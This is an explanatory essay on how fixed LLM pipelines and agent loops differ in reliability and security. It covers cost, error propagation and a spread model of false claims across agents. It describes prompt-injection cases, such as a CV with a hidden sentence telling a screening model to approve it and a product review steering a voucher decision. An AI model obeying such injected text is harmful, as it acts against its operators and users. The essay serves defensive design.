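# How the structure of fixed LLM pipelines affects their reliability and security

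## Pipelines, agent loops and prompt injection

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. Most products that use one surround it with ordinary software that supplies its input and acts on its output. In many products, this software runs the same sequence of steps every time. For example, it might use a model to judge whether a question needs a lookup, fetch some documents, and then use a model to write an answer. Other products leave the sequence to the model, which picks each action after seeing the result of the last one. The choice between these designs affects how mistakes spread through a system and how much harm hostile text can do once it gets in.

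### Model calls, tools and retrieval

A model call is a single request to a model. The model takes in text, called the context, and produces more text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. The context usually holds a system prompt, in which the developer sets out the task and the rules, then the user's message, and often documents or earlier parts of the conversation. Nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the surrounding software puts it into the next context.

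A tool is a function in ordinary code, such as a search, a database query or a payment, that a model can invoke by writing out the function's name and arguments. The surrounding software runs the function and, in many systems, adds the result to the model's context. Retrieval means fetching documents relevant to a request, so that a model can answer from them as well as from what it learned in training. Some systems retrieve documents for every request, and others only when the model outputs a retrieval call.

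### Fixed pipelines and agent loops

In a fixed pipeline, a programmer sets the steps and the permitted routes between them in code before any input arrives. The pipeline can be drawn as a directed graph. Each node is a step, either a single model call or a piece of ordinary code, and each arrow is a handoff of whatever one step passes to the next. Where several arrows leave a node, code chooses between them based on a value, which may well come from a model. If a model labels a message "refund request", the run goes down the refund branch, but no label can send it down a branch that the programmer didn't write.

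The topology of such a system is the pattern of which steps receive which other steps' output. Two pipelines with identical steps can have different topologies. For example, the last step might receive only the previous step's output in one pipeline, but also receive the user's original message in the other.

*From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers design such systems, defines a reusable graph template with five parts: the nodes, the directed edges, the settings of each node (such as its prompt and model), a policy for routing between nodes, and the changes the system may make to the graph while it is in use. The survey distinguishes this template from the "realized graph", which is the part of the structure that a particular run uses, and from the execution trace, which is the record of what happened in that run.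 In a fixed pipeline, only the template is fixed, so two runs can take different branches, and the models may produce different text even on the same branch.

An agent loop has no such graph. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, give a compact formal version. Let T be the user's task, and let Aᵢ and Oᵢ be the action and the observation of round i. At the start of round t the model's context is the whole history so far,

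Hₜ = (T, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁),

and the model, acting as a policy π, samples its next action from that history:

Aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ).

An action can contain text and any number of tool calls. The software executes the calls, and their results (a web page, a database record, an error code) become the observation Oₜ, which joins the history for the next round. The loop stops when the model produces an action without a tool call. The developer still decides which tools exist and often caps the number of rounds, but in every round the model determines which tools run, in what order and with what arguments, based on all earlier observations.

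The common names for the two designs come from *Building effective agents*, a post that Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of the AI company Anthropic published in December 2024. It divides "agentic systems" into workflows, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", and agents, in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A fixed pipeline is a workflow in this sense, and an agent loop is an agent. In a short note on the post, also titled *Building effective agents*, the software developer Willison complained that most people who used the word "agent" assumed everyone else shared their definition, and he had seen people apply it to a single model with tools attached. Spring AI's *Building Effective Agents*, the documentation of a programming framework, adopts the post's distinction almost word for word, and Anthropic's later guide, *Building Effective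 AI Agents*, keeps it.

Schluntz and Zhang recommend workflows for well-defined tasks, where predictability matters, and agents for open-ended problems where no one can know the number of steps in advance. They base this advice on their work with customers and report no measurements to support it.

### Cases in between

The line between the two is less clear than the definitions suggest, because a fixed pipeline can contain a loop. In one of the workflow patterns in Anthropic's post, one model drafts a response and a second criticises it, in a loop, until the second model approves the response. If code limits the number of rounds, this is still a fixed pipeline, because each round repeats steps that the programmer wrote and the models can influence only how often those steps run. Yue and colleagues likewise classify a branch that retries a failed retrieval once as static, because the template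 already contains the retry.

In another pattern from the post, orchestrator-workers, a central model breaks a task into subtasks that nobody defined in advance and assigns each one to a separate model call. Anthropic counts this as a workflow, but it doesn't meet the stricter definition of a fixed pipeline because a model creates part of the structure after seeing the input.

A third kind of system writes a new plan for each request and then freezes it. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a design in which a planning model reads the user's request, a list of the available tools and short descriptions of stored results. The model writes a complete plan, which may include branches and loops, before any tool runs. A conventional program then executes the plan and cannot add, remove or reorder steps. Nothing that the tools return goes back to the planner. Yue and colleagues class such plans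 as dynamic because their structure doesn't exist until a request arrives. That seems right, and such a system is not a fixed pipeline. But it runs like one once execution starts, which is why designers also use frozen plans as a defence.

Yue and colleagues also call a system dynamic if it switches parts of a larger fixed graph on or off for each input. Such a system still meets the definition of a fixed pipeline, because every route in it existed before the input did. For security, the more useful test is whether the set of possible actions was already fixed when untrusted text arrived. Untrusted text is any text that someone other than the operator or the user could have written or altered.

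### One stream for instructions and data

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input to make the model follow an instruction that its operator or user did not give. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, illustrates it with a recruitment tool. The tool sends a model instructions to score whether a CV meets the requirements, followed by the CV. An applicant with no access to the tool hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text is in material that the system reads later. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the prompt.

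The attack is possible because the system prompt, the user's message and the retrieved documents all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Software usually marks the boundaries with labels such as "system" and "user", but the labels are tokens in the same sequence. *LLMON* (2026) points out that every token a model generates depends on all the tokens before it, and that chat roles do not by themselves enforce any separation between instructions and data. A developer can make an attack harder by training the model to give the system prompt priority, or by wrapping a document in markers and adding a warning. None of these measures is a hard security boundary, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes this point about delimiters, role labels and warnings.

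Older technologies had a similar weakness, which engineers removed by separating commands from data. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, describes how the telephone network once carried its control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a person could whistle commands to the switch. A new signalling standard in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases had a comparable problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this because the program sends the command and the user's values separately, and the database engine never interprets a value as a command.

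David C thinks the comparison with databases misleads people, because the remedy has no counterpart in current models. A database engine handles commands and values differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token, whatever the source of the earlier ones. He would rather treat the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a component that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Classical confused deputies can be repaired, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that designers should therefore put their effort into ordinary code that limits what the model can do.

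David C says that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible. It argues that a model that represents all text in the same way cannot reliably recover where a passage came from, that untrusted content enters the computations that determine the model's behaviour, and that no finite amount of training can cover the infinitely many ways to phrase the same instruction. Even if the proof is sound, it applies only to architectures without enforced separation of control and data. Researchers are already trying alternatives, such as the models in *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026), which receive the system prompt and the user's input as separate streams. The single stream is thus a design choice, but the proof may still apply to models with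 separate streams, since they must combine the streams to produce an answer.

The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project ranked prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of risks for LLM applications, for the third year running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that recorded incidents are still relatively few.

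### Control flow and data flow

What an injected instruction can do depends on whether it reaches a system's control flow (which actions run and in what order) or its data flow (which values reach which actions).

For example, a library might run a program every morning that compares the due date of each loan with today's date and emails the borrower a reminder if the book is overdue. The control flow is the loop over the loans, the comparison, and the choice between sending a reminder and moving on. The data flow is the path of the due date into the comparison and of the email address into the message. Someone who tampers with the list of loans could change an address, in which case the program would perform the right actions but send the reminder to the wrong person. They could also change a due date so that the program skips a reminder it should have sent. They could not make it delete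 the borrower's account, because the program contains no such action.

Girrens and Wang apply the same two terms to systems with language models. An attack on control flow influences which tools run and in what order, while an attack on data flow gets an attacker's value into a sensitive call. Their example is an invoice with a false bank account. A payment assistant can follow the user's intended steps and still pay the wrong person, even if the invoice contains no instructions. He et al. separate the two kinds of attack by whether the attacker's goal requires a tool that the user's task does not. If it does not, they consider the attack harder to stop, because taking tools away from the model would also prevent the legitimate task.

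The changed due date is hard to classify under either account. It altered which actions ran, so Girrens and Wang's wording would make it an attack on control flow, yet the program did only what its author had provided for. For fixed pipelines, it makes more sense to distinguish the attacks by whether the system stays within its permitted plan. Control-flow hijacking makes the system take an action outside that plan, while a data-flow attack corrupts either the inputs to permitted actions or the choice between permitted branches. By these definitions, the false address and the changed due date are both data-flow attacks.

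### The support pipeline

A shop's customer support assistant brings these elements together. It has four steps.

| Step | Carried out by | Reads | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide | a model | the customer's message | a choice: product pages and reviews, the customer's order record, or no lookup |
| 2. Retrieve | code | the choice from step 1 | the text of the chosen material, if any |
| 3. Generate | a model | the customer's message and the retrieved text | a reply |
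| 4. Send | code | the reply | a message to the customer |

This support pipeline is fixed, with one three-way branch. A model picks the branch, and code does everything that affects the outside world. The shop could instead have built an agent loop by giving one model tools to read reviews, open order records and send messages, and letting it work until it had an answer. Anthropic's post lists customer support among the natural uses for agents, but it also includes a customer service example of a workflow, which sorts incoming queries into refund requests, technical problems and general questions.

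The attacker in this example can only write a product review. He cannot change the prompts, the code, the order records or the customer's message. His text enters at step 2, and only in runs where step 1 has chosen product pages and reviews. It then goes into the context of step 3, along with the customer's question. It never reaches step 1, because no arrow in the graph leads back there. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classes retrieved documents as "partially trusted" and observes that most research trusts them. The shop cannot safely trust its reviews, because strangers write them.

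In a variant of the pipeline, step 3 outputs both the reply and a yes-or-no answer on whether the customer's complaint is justified. If the answer is yes, code issues a voucher. The programmer wrote both branches, so issuing a voucher is a permitted action. But the model's answer now determines which branch runs, and the model produces that answer after reading text that the attacker may have written.

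## What fixing the sequence controls and what it gives up

By fixing the sequence of steps, a programmer limits in advance what the pipeline can do. The support pipeline can read the shop's product pages and reviews, read the customer's own order record, and send that customer one message, and no input can make it do anything else. For each customer message, it makes two model calls and at most one lookup. Each step also has its own permissions. The models in steps 1 and 3 have no tools, the code in step 2 can read but not write, and only step 4 can send anything.

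The shop's engineers can add tests and logs at each handoff. They can run step 1 alone on a few hundred messages with known correct labels, or give step 3 an empty document and see what it writes. If a customer complains about a reply, they can check the logged handoffs to see whether the decision, the lookup or the writing went wrong.

### Counting the routes

The support pipeline has three routes, one for each choice that step 1 can make, and an engineer can test all of them. Suppose the shop instead builds an agent with four tools (reading reviews, opening order records, issuing vouchers and sending messages) and lets it make up to six calls. Any call can go to any tool, so there are 4ᵏ possible sequences of k calls, and the total is

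4⁰ + 4¹ + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ + 4⁶ = 5,461.

This counts only the names of the tools. Each call also takes arguments, such as an order number or the text of a message, so the number of possible runs is far larger. Most of the sequences will never occur, because a competent model has no reason to issue six vouchers in a row. But the code permits them, so an engineer who wants to exclude one has to trust the model or write another rule. A rule that no tool may run twice, for instance, leaves only 65 sequences.

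The two designs also differ in how much text the models read, which largely determines the cost. Suppose the context starts with b tokens and each tool result adds r. Ignoring the model's own output, an agent that makes n tool calls reads

(n + 1)b + r · n(n + 1)/2

tokens in total, because each new model call reads all the earlier results again. With six tool calls that comes to 7b + 21r, compared with 2b + r for the support pipeline when it does a lookup. A cap on the number of calls limits the agent's cost as well, but the limit is much higher and the cost of a given run is hard to predict. Chen, Razkenari and colleagues (2026), in *Is GraphRAG Needed?*, found that token use in their agents depended mainly on the number of successive tool calls, and less on how much text each call retrieved.

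The programmer does not control what each model call produces. Code can check that step 1 produced one of the three permitted labels, but not that the label is right. Step 3 may promise a refund that the shop doesn't offer, and step 4 will send it to the customer.

### How a fixed sequence fails

Suppose a customer asks why her coffee machine hasn't arrived, and step 1 chooses the product pages because the message names a product. Step 3 then receives a description of the machine and cannot request the order record, so even an excellent model in step 3 could not tell her where the parcel is.

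*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a fixed retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) pipeline misjudges whether a query needs a lookup. The pipeline's router, a piece of code, compared each query with stored examples of queries that do and do not need a lookup, and adopted the label of the closest matches. The test used 500 queries from each of three datasets, and half the queries in each needed a lookup. The router missed about 5% of the needed lookups on questions about finance and English grammar, and about 16% on FEVER, a set of factual claims to check against Wikipedia. No later step in a fixed pipeline can make up for a missed lookup.

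A designer can avoid these misses by retrieving every time, but then half of the lookups in this test would be unnecessary. An unneeded lookup takes time and adds irrelevant text to the context of the step that writes the answer. In the support pipeline, it may also expose that step to a review written by a stranger.

Other steps can do harm when they run on every input. Ferrazzi and colleagues' pipeline always rewrote the query as a short passage that might answer it, and searched for documents similar to that passage. They scored retrieval with NDCG@10, which reaches 100 when the relevant documents are at the top of the first ten results. Rewriting raised the score on FEVER from 66.2 to 81.1, but lowered it on finance from 45.3 to 43.5 and on grammar from 45.8 to 42.8.

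Retrieval can also return nothing or irrelevant text, and a simple pipeline passes the result on regardless. In one fixed pipeline that Chen and colleagues tested on medical questions, the document search found 73.9% of the correct answers, and the model still had to write something when the answer was missing. Code can detect an empty result and ask the customer for more detail. Irrelevant text is harder to catch because ordinary code can't distinguish it from relevant text, and using a model call to judge relevance adds cost and can produce wrong judgments.

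Finally, a fixed pipeline can fail on requests that its designer did not foresee. A customer might ask whether a filter on the shop's website fits the machine she bought in March. The answer requires both the product page and her order record, but step 1 can choose only one. The shop can add a fourth route for such questions once it notices them, but it cannot list every combination in advance.

### How an agent loop fails

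An agent could handle the filter question by opening the order record and then the product page. But after every result it has to decide whether it has enough information to answer, and it can stop too early or keep looking when it already has enough.

Chen and colleagues describe an agent that kept searching for too long. When asked why prostate cancer cases rise in farming areas of California, it searched the same medical database thirteen times with slightly different queries. The accumulated results repeatedly exceeded the amount of text the model could take in, and the agent finally reported that it had found limited information.

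Ferrazzi and colleagues' agent retrieved too rarely on FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark. It could either call a retrieval tool or answer directly, and it made only 49.3% of the lookups it should have made. Their other scores imply that about 94% of the lookups it did make were justified. They attribute the low figure to excessive retrieval, but their baseline, which always retrieves, scores 100% on the same measure. Perhaps the model relied on what it had learned in training to judge the claims.

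A loop can in principle correct a bad first search, but this agent searched again in only about 10% of cases. When it did, on average 53% of the documents it received were the same as before.

Agents also behave differently from one run to the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task and measured how much the runs differed. For T tasks, their outcome consistency is

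C_out = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²,

where p̂ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at task t. An agent that always succeeds at a task scores 1 on it, as does an agent that always fails, because the measure is meant to be separate from accuracy. An agent that succeeds in three runs out of five scores 0.04. Two further measures compare the paths that the agent took, one by the mix of actions and the other by their order. A measure of resource consistency captures how much cost, time and the number of calls vary between runs.

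The tasks were 165 problems from GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 simulated airline customer service cases from the τ-bench benchmark. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, even though Rabanser and colleagues removed deliberate randomness from the models' output wherever the settings allowed it. Agents tended to choose similar types of action in each run but perform them in different orders. The computing resources they used also varied widely, especially on GAIA.

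A fixed pipeline would score well on measures of path by design, because two runs on the same branch perform the same steps in the same order. Outcomes can still differ, since the branch and the reply can vary between runs. Rabanser and colleagues didn't test any fixed pipelines, so their results don't show how much a fixed sequence would help.

### Fixed and agentic retrieval compared

Three studies from 2026 compare fixed and agentic retrieval directly. Ferrazzi and colleagues compared a fixed pipeline of router, rewriter, retriever, reranker and generator to an agent with a single retrieval tool. A reranker is a small model that sorts the retrieved documents by relevance. They tested the parts separately and then had a judge model rate the final answers.

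| Measure | Data | Fixed pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup decisions (F1) | Finance | 95.7 | 98.8 |
| Lookup decisions (F1) | Grammar | 96.6 | 99.8 |
| Lookup decisions (F1) | FEVER | 87.9 | 64.6 |
| Retrieval with rewriting (NDCG@10) | Average of four datasets | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| Retrieval with reranking or repeated search (NDCG@10) | Average of two datasets | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| Answers judged correct, Qwen3-32B | Finance | 95.5% | 91.8% |
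| Input tokens per query, Qwen3-32B | Finance | 1,743 | 4,766 |
| Time per query, Qwen3-32B | Finance | 62.6 s | 93.8 s |

F1 reflects both the share of needed lookups that a system made and the share of its lookups that were needed. On clearly defined subjects, the agent was better at deciding when to search. It was also better at rewriting queries, and its largest gain from this was on Natural Questions, a set of general questions, where it scored 51.7 and the fixed pipeline 43.9. The fixed pipeline was better at selecting documents, but only it had a reranker, which Ferrazzi and colleagues suggest adding to agents. Across five models, the agent used on average 2.7 times as many input tokens as the fixed pipeline on finance questions and 3.6 times as many on grammar questions.

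Chen and colleagues made a closer comparison by giving a fixed workflow and an agent the same components. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to answer medical questions, about 109 judging by the reported percentages, and counted how often the first answer was correct. The fixed workflow, which reformulated the query, retrieved documents, reranked them and wrote an answer, got 68 right. The agent that could use the same components as tools got 71, and an agent with only the retrieval tool got 75. With so few questions, these differences could be due to chance.

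They also tested a much simpler fixed pipeline that retrieved once and then generated an answer, using documents that listed each item's direct relations to other items. It got 76 right, so adding the relations to the documents achieved as much as letting the model control the search. The agent with only the retrieval tool used about 237,000 tokens per question. Removing duplicate documents from its context reduced its token use to 192,000 and its score to 69. Chen and colleagues give no token count for the fixed workflow, but another of their fixed pipelines, which also searched a graph of medical relations, used about 49,000 and got 70 right.

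The third study, *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026), uses six sets of general knowledge questions and the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Its baseline retrieves once and then answers. Search-o1 is a free loop in which the model decides when to search, and Search-R1 is a similar loop whose model received extra training for the task. GraphSearch follows a prescribed order in which it splits the question into smaller ones, searches for each, checks the evidence and searches again if something is missing. Since the model chooses how to split the question, GraphSearch falls between a fixed pipeline and an agent loop. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the reference answer word for word when every system used ordinary document search.

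| Dataset | Single retrieval | Search-o1 | Search-R1 | GraphSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6 | 38.2 | 48.7 | 58.3 |
| PopQA | 32.1 | 25.6 | 33.1 | 36.3 |
| TriviaQA | 58.6 | 58.7 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| HotpotQA | 19.0 | 33.8 | 35.8 | 38.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 35.5 | 29.6 | 33.6 | 47.4 |
| Musique | 21.0 | 12.6 | 14.4 | 13.3 |

The free loop did worse than a single retrieval on four of the six sets. GraphSearch beat the single retrieval on five and the free loop on all six. Repeated search should help most on the last three sets, whose questions require several facts from different documents, but HotpotQA is the only one where all three systems that search repeatedly improved. At least for a small model, then, the freedom to search again helped little without a prescribed way to use it.

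Neither design was consistently more accurate across the studies. Agents did better when queries varied and the model could identify what was needed, while fixed pipelines did better when one good search was enough or when a specialised component such as a reranker did the selection. The difference in token use is clearer, since agents used several times as many tokens as fixed pipelines in both studies that allow a comparison.

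### Building workflows for reuse

Even if careful design helps, few people would pay to have a program built and tested just to make one hotel booking. Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues (2026) propose sharing that cost among users in *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store*. They argue that an agent that makes up a plan and carries it out within seconds delivers an untested prototype, because it skips the design, testing and staged release that made ordinary software fairly dependable.

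In their proposal, a user's local agent first looks for a suitable workflow in a shared repository. If it finds none, a team of AI agents writes a new one, tests it, attacks it and releases it in stages, with human experts reviewing it where necessary. Other users can then run the same workflow with their own details. Geambasu and colleagues compare this reuse to caching in computer systems, which works because requests are less varied than they appear.

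Geambasu and colleagues give the example of a request to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended in an email. An ordinary agent searches the inbox, where anyone can send text, with access to tools that can spend money or delete files. In the engineered version, a model checks each incoming email for a recommendation of a place to stay and extracts the location, dates and link. Code then shows a booking button if the link leads to a trusted site, and the booking goes ahead only if the user clicks. They say that an attacker who hijacks the classification can at worst produce a misplaced link. They acknowledge that the model may still extract the wrong details, so a user who clicks without checking the dates could book the wrong week.

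Requests that match no workflow remain a problem. The local agent can refuse them or wait until a new workflow is ready. It can also chain existing workflows, although nobody may have tested that combination. Or it can act immediately as an ordinary agent while the system builds a workflow for next time, but then the first user gets none of the protection. Broader workflows would match more requests, but each extra option they allow makes them harder to constrain and test. An attacker could also try to plant a malicious workflow in a shared repository or divert requests from a legitimate one.

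Geambasu and colleagues report no experiments. They hypothesize that AI-driven engineering can produce more reliable workflows than improvisation, and that people make similar enough requests for reuse to justify building the workflows. GraphSearch's lead over the free loop modestly supports the first hypothesis, but only for question answering. The second depends on what people ask their assistants to do, which none of these studies measured.

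### The case for agents and the effect of better models

The best argument for agents is that designers cannot foresee most of what people will ask. The 5,461 sequences that make the shop's agent hard to test also include useful combinations that no programmer had to write. Even where designers know the task, the structure they impose may make the results worse. Chen and colleagues' agent did slightly better without the reformulation and reranking tools. Ferrazzi and colleagues also point out that their agent needed no hand-made examples to decide when to search, whereas the router did.

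Better models could strengthen this argument. A model that always chose the right action would need no prescribed sequence, and it would also be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfectly accurate model, but reply that current models are far from that accurate. Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how easy they are to deploy. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its developers can find those tasks and route them elsewhere, but not if it fails on different tasks from run to run.

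Their data so far support the reply. Across the models they tested, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, accuracy improved greatly but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the structured airline tasks and hardly at all on the open-ended GAIA tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can find more ways to solve a problem.

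The retrieval studies are weaker evidence about current agents because they used older or smaller models. When Fan and colleagues also tried a 32-billion-parameter model on four datasets, Search-o1 improved on all of them, and its score on Natural Questions rose from 38.2 to 51.8. They did not run the single retrieval with the larger model, so the gap between the two designs may have narrowed or stayed the same. Ferrazzi and colleagues varied the model in both designs, and better models improved both. On finance questions, the agent led by 58.4% to 51.4% with the smallest model, but the fixed pipeline led by about three to four points with each of the three larger ones.

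A large enough improvement in models would weaken the accuracy argument for a fixed sequence, because fewer small errors would accumulate over many steps. It would do less to weaken the argument for a fixed sequence as a way to enforce limits. A shop may still want to know its maximum cost per message, or to be certain that no message can trigger six vouchers. A more accurate model makes exceeding these limits less likely, but a fixed sequence with no path to exceeding them makes it impossible, as long as the code is correct.

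## How errors pass from step to step

A fixed sequence rules out many actions, but it doesn't stop a wrong output at one step from becoming the input of the next. Suppose that in the support pipeline, step 1 chooses the right lookup for 95% of messages, step 2 finds the text it should for 90%, and step 3 writes a correct reply for 95%. Step 4 is simple code, so assume that it always works. If the failures are independent and no step repairs an earlier mistake, the share of customers who get a correct reply is

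0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81.

Almost one reply in five is wrong, although no single step fails more than one time in ten. By the same product rule, n steps that each succeed with probability p all succeed with probability pⁿ. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, ten steps all succeed in 60% of runs, and twenty steps in 36%.

### Shared causes and repairs

The result changes when failures have a common cause. Suppose that 10% of messages are hard, perhaps because the customer asks about two orders at once. All three steps always succeed on the other 90%. On the hard messages, the lookup always fails, and steps 1 and 3 each fail half the time. The separate success rates are still 95%, 90% and 95%, but the pipeline now gets 90% of replies right because the failures occur on the same messages. If the failures never coincided, they would spoil 5% + 10% + 5% = 20% of runs and leave 80%. Without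 repairs, the pipeline's success rate must be between 80% and 90%, so the product rule is close to the worst case here. The average doesn't show that customers who send hard messages never get a correct reply.

Steps that share a model can also fail on the same messages, which does harm when one step could otherwise catch another's mistake. Step 3 reads the customer's message as well as the retrieved text, so it can point out that the text doesn't answer the question. Step 1 chooses the wrong lookup for 5% of messages, so if step 3 catches 60% of those errors, 2% of messages have an uncaught error. If both steps use the same model and misread those messages in the same way, step 3 catches none of the errors and the rate stays at 5%. A larger model may not help. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models reached near-total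 consensus and corrected almost no errors, while small models kept more independence.

Repairs matter most in long pipelines. Let a be the chance that a step's output is right when its input is right, and b the chance that it is right when its input is wrong. If cₖ is the probability that the output of step k is right, then

cₖ₊₁ = a·cₖ + b·(1 − cₖ).

With b = 0, this is the product rule again, and the probability falls towards zero as steps are added. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.2, the probability levels off at b/(1 − a + b) = 0.8, so it is about 80% after twenty steps, compared with 36% when b = 0. In some tasks, errors are unlikely to be repaired. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of long-term planning, where early errors compound because there is no known right answer to check a plan against.

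### Adopted, corrected and ignored errors

Suppose step 2 of the support pipeline fetches the page for the wrong coffee machine. Step 3 adopts the error if its reply quotes that machine's warranty. It corrects the error if the reply says the page describes a different model and asks which one the customer bought. It ignores the error if the customer only asked about Saturday deliveries, which are the same for every product.

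*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines adoption similarly. A step has adopted a false claim if its output implies the claim, or if the output's conclusion would no longer hold without the claim. A step can therefore adopt a claim without repeating its wording, and a step that mentions a claim only to reject it has not adopted it.

In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) traced what happened to 3,044 errors in 1,828 recorded runs of multi-agent systems, in which several model-driven agents work on one task. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to find and classify the errors.

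| What happened to the error | Share |
|---|---|
| The same agent corrected it | 20.3% |
| The same agent found another way to do the task | 14.3% |
| A managing agent redirected the work | 9.8% |
| Another agent repaired it | 1.4% |
| Later work carried it forward unrepaired | 17.6% |
| Trivial cases, such as retries and errors with no effect | 36.6% |

Two people checked a sample of 73 errors. Both accepted 64 of them, and they agreed on what had happened to the error in 89% of those 64 cases. At least one such error occurred in 54.3% of the runs that reached a right answer.

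Most of the repairs in the table depend on an agent getting another turn. In one example, an agent opened the wrong web page, saw that it held nothing useful and went to the right one. In a fixed pipeline where each step runs once, only a later step can repair an error that an earlier step passed on. The closest category in the table is repair by another agent, with 42 cases, compared with 536 errors that later work carried forward. These figures may understate how often later steps would repair errors, because agents that fixed their own mistakes left fewer for others to find. But the study left out errors that decided a run's outcome on their own, so it provides little evidence of how often the worst errors get repaired.

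Huang and colleagues also replayed failed runs from the step where an error occurred, once unchanged and once with that step corrected. In MetaGPT, a framework that passes work through a series of roles, 47.2% of failed runs succeeded with the correction, compared with 1.0% when replayed unchanged. Four of the seven setups showed a clear gain. In one of the others, a set of maths problems, 42.1% of failed runs succeeded when replayed unchanged, so many of the original failures were due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the corrections, while Qwen3.6-27B had produced some of the runs, so part of the gain may come from a stronger model's help.

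### A model of how an error spreads

Xie and colleagues model the spread of a single false claim as if it were an infection. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that step i has adopted the claim by round t, and let N(i) be the set of steps whose output it reads. If one of those steps has adopted the claim, it passes the claim on to step i in the next round with probability β. A step that has adopted the claim drops it again with probability δ, which covers self-correction, outside checks and forgetting. The update equation is

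sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)·sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))·[1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β·sⱼ(t))],

where the product runs over all j in N(i). The term before the plus sign is the chance that step i already held the claim and kept it. The term after it is the chance that step i did not hold the claim but picked it up from at least one source. With β = 0.5 and two sources that both hold the claim, for example, that chance is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The average of sᵢ(t) over all steps is the coverage, S(t).

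The model simplifies by treating each source as a separate chance of adoption and by using the same β and δ for every step. Two earlier outputs that repeat the same claim may well be more or less convincing than two independent attempts.

While few steps hold the claim, the equation is approximately linear:

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA]·s(t).

Here s(t) is the list of all the probabilities and I is the identity matrix. A is the connection matrix, which has a 1 in row i and column j if step i reads step j's output, and a 0 otherwise. From this, Xie and colleagues derive a test for early growth:

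β·ρ(A) > δ.

The spectral radius of the connection matrix, ρ(A), is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. It measures how strongly the connections alone multiply whatever repeatedly passes through them. If every step starts with one unit of error, and in each round replaces its error with the sum of its sources' errors, then in the long run the total error grows by a factor of ρ(A) per round.

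In a mesh of five agents, each agent reads the other four, so the total quadruples every round and the spectral radius is 4. In a star, a central agent exchanges messages with four workers that don't read each other. The central agent passes its full amount to each worker in one round and gets all four copies back in the next, so the total quadruples every two rounds and the spectral radius is 2. In a chain of five, each unit moves one step per round until it leaves the last agent, so nothing is left after five rounds and the spectral radius is 0.

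### The growth test on a chain

For a chain, the left-hand side of the test is therefore zero whatever the value of β, so the test never signals growth. The same is true of every acyclic graph, where no path of arrows leads back to its start, so a fixed pipeline without a loop always passes the test, however readily its steps adopt errors.

Yet an error can easily reach the end of such a pipeline. Xie and colleagues' fitted value of β for a chain is 0.92. If step 1 of a four-step chain makes an error and each handoff passes it on with that probability, it reaches step 4 with probability

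0.92³ ≈ 0.78.

The test measures whether an error keeps multiplying through repeated exchanges, so it is informative only if the pipeline contains a loop. If one step drafts and another criticises the draft and sends it back, the spectral radius of that pair is 1, and the test compares β with δ directly. For a shop whose pipeline runs in a single pass, the chance that an error reaches the customer is more useful.

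The figure of 0.78 is an illustration, not a measurement. When Xie and colleagues fitted their model, they gave every step the same starting probability, the average coverage observed after the first round. The fitted β therefore describes how the average rises, not how an error passes across one particular handoff.

Their fitting experiment used a strict chain, in which each step reads only the output of the step before it. In their LangChain runs, each step received all the earlier outputs, and in their MetaGPT runs, later roles read several earlier documents, although the paper labels both as chains. An error can therefore reach a later step by more than one route. With β = 0.593, the value they fitted to attacks on MetaGPT, an error in step 1 of a strict four-step chain would reach step 4 with probability 0.21. If every step reads all earlier outputs, and each output that contains the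 error is a separate chance of adoption, the probability rises to 0.84. Both graphs are acyclic, so the spectral radius is zero for each and the test gives the same result.

Xie and colleagues describe the test as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk. They report the margin β·ρ(A) − δ for only two specific systems, a star and a mesh.

### Spread in chains, stars and meshes

To fit the model, Xie and colleagues gave a random codeword to a starting agent and counted an agent as infected if its output contained that exact codeword. They ran 20 five-round trials for each arrangement of five agents. The spectral radii below follow from their definitions of the graphs.

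| Arrangement | Spectral radius | β | δ | Test signals growth | Final coverage |
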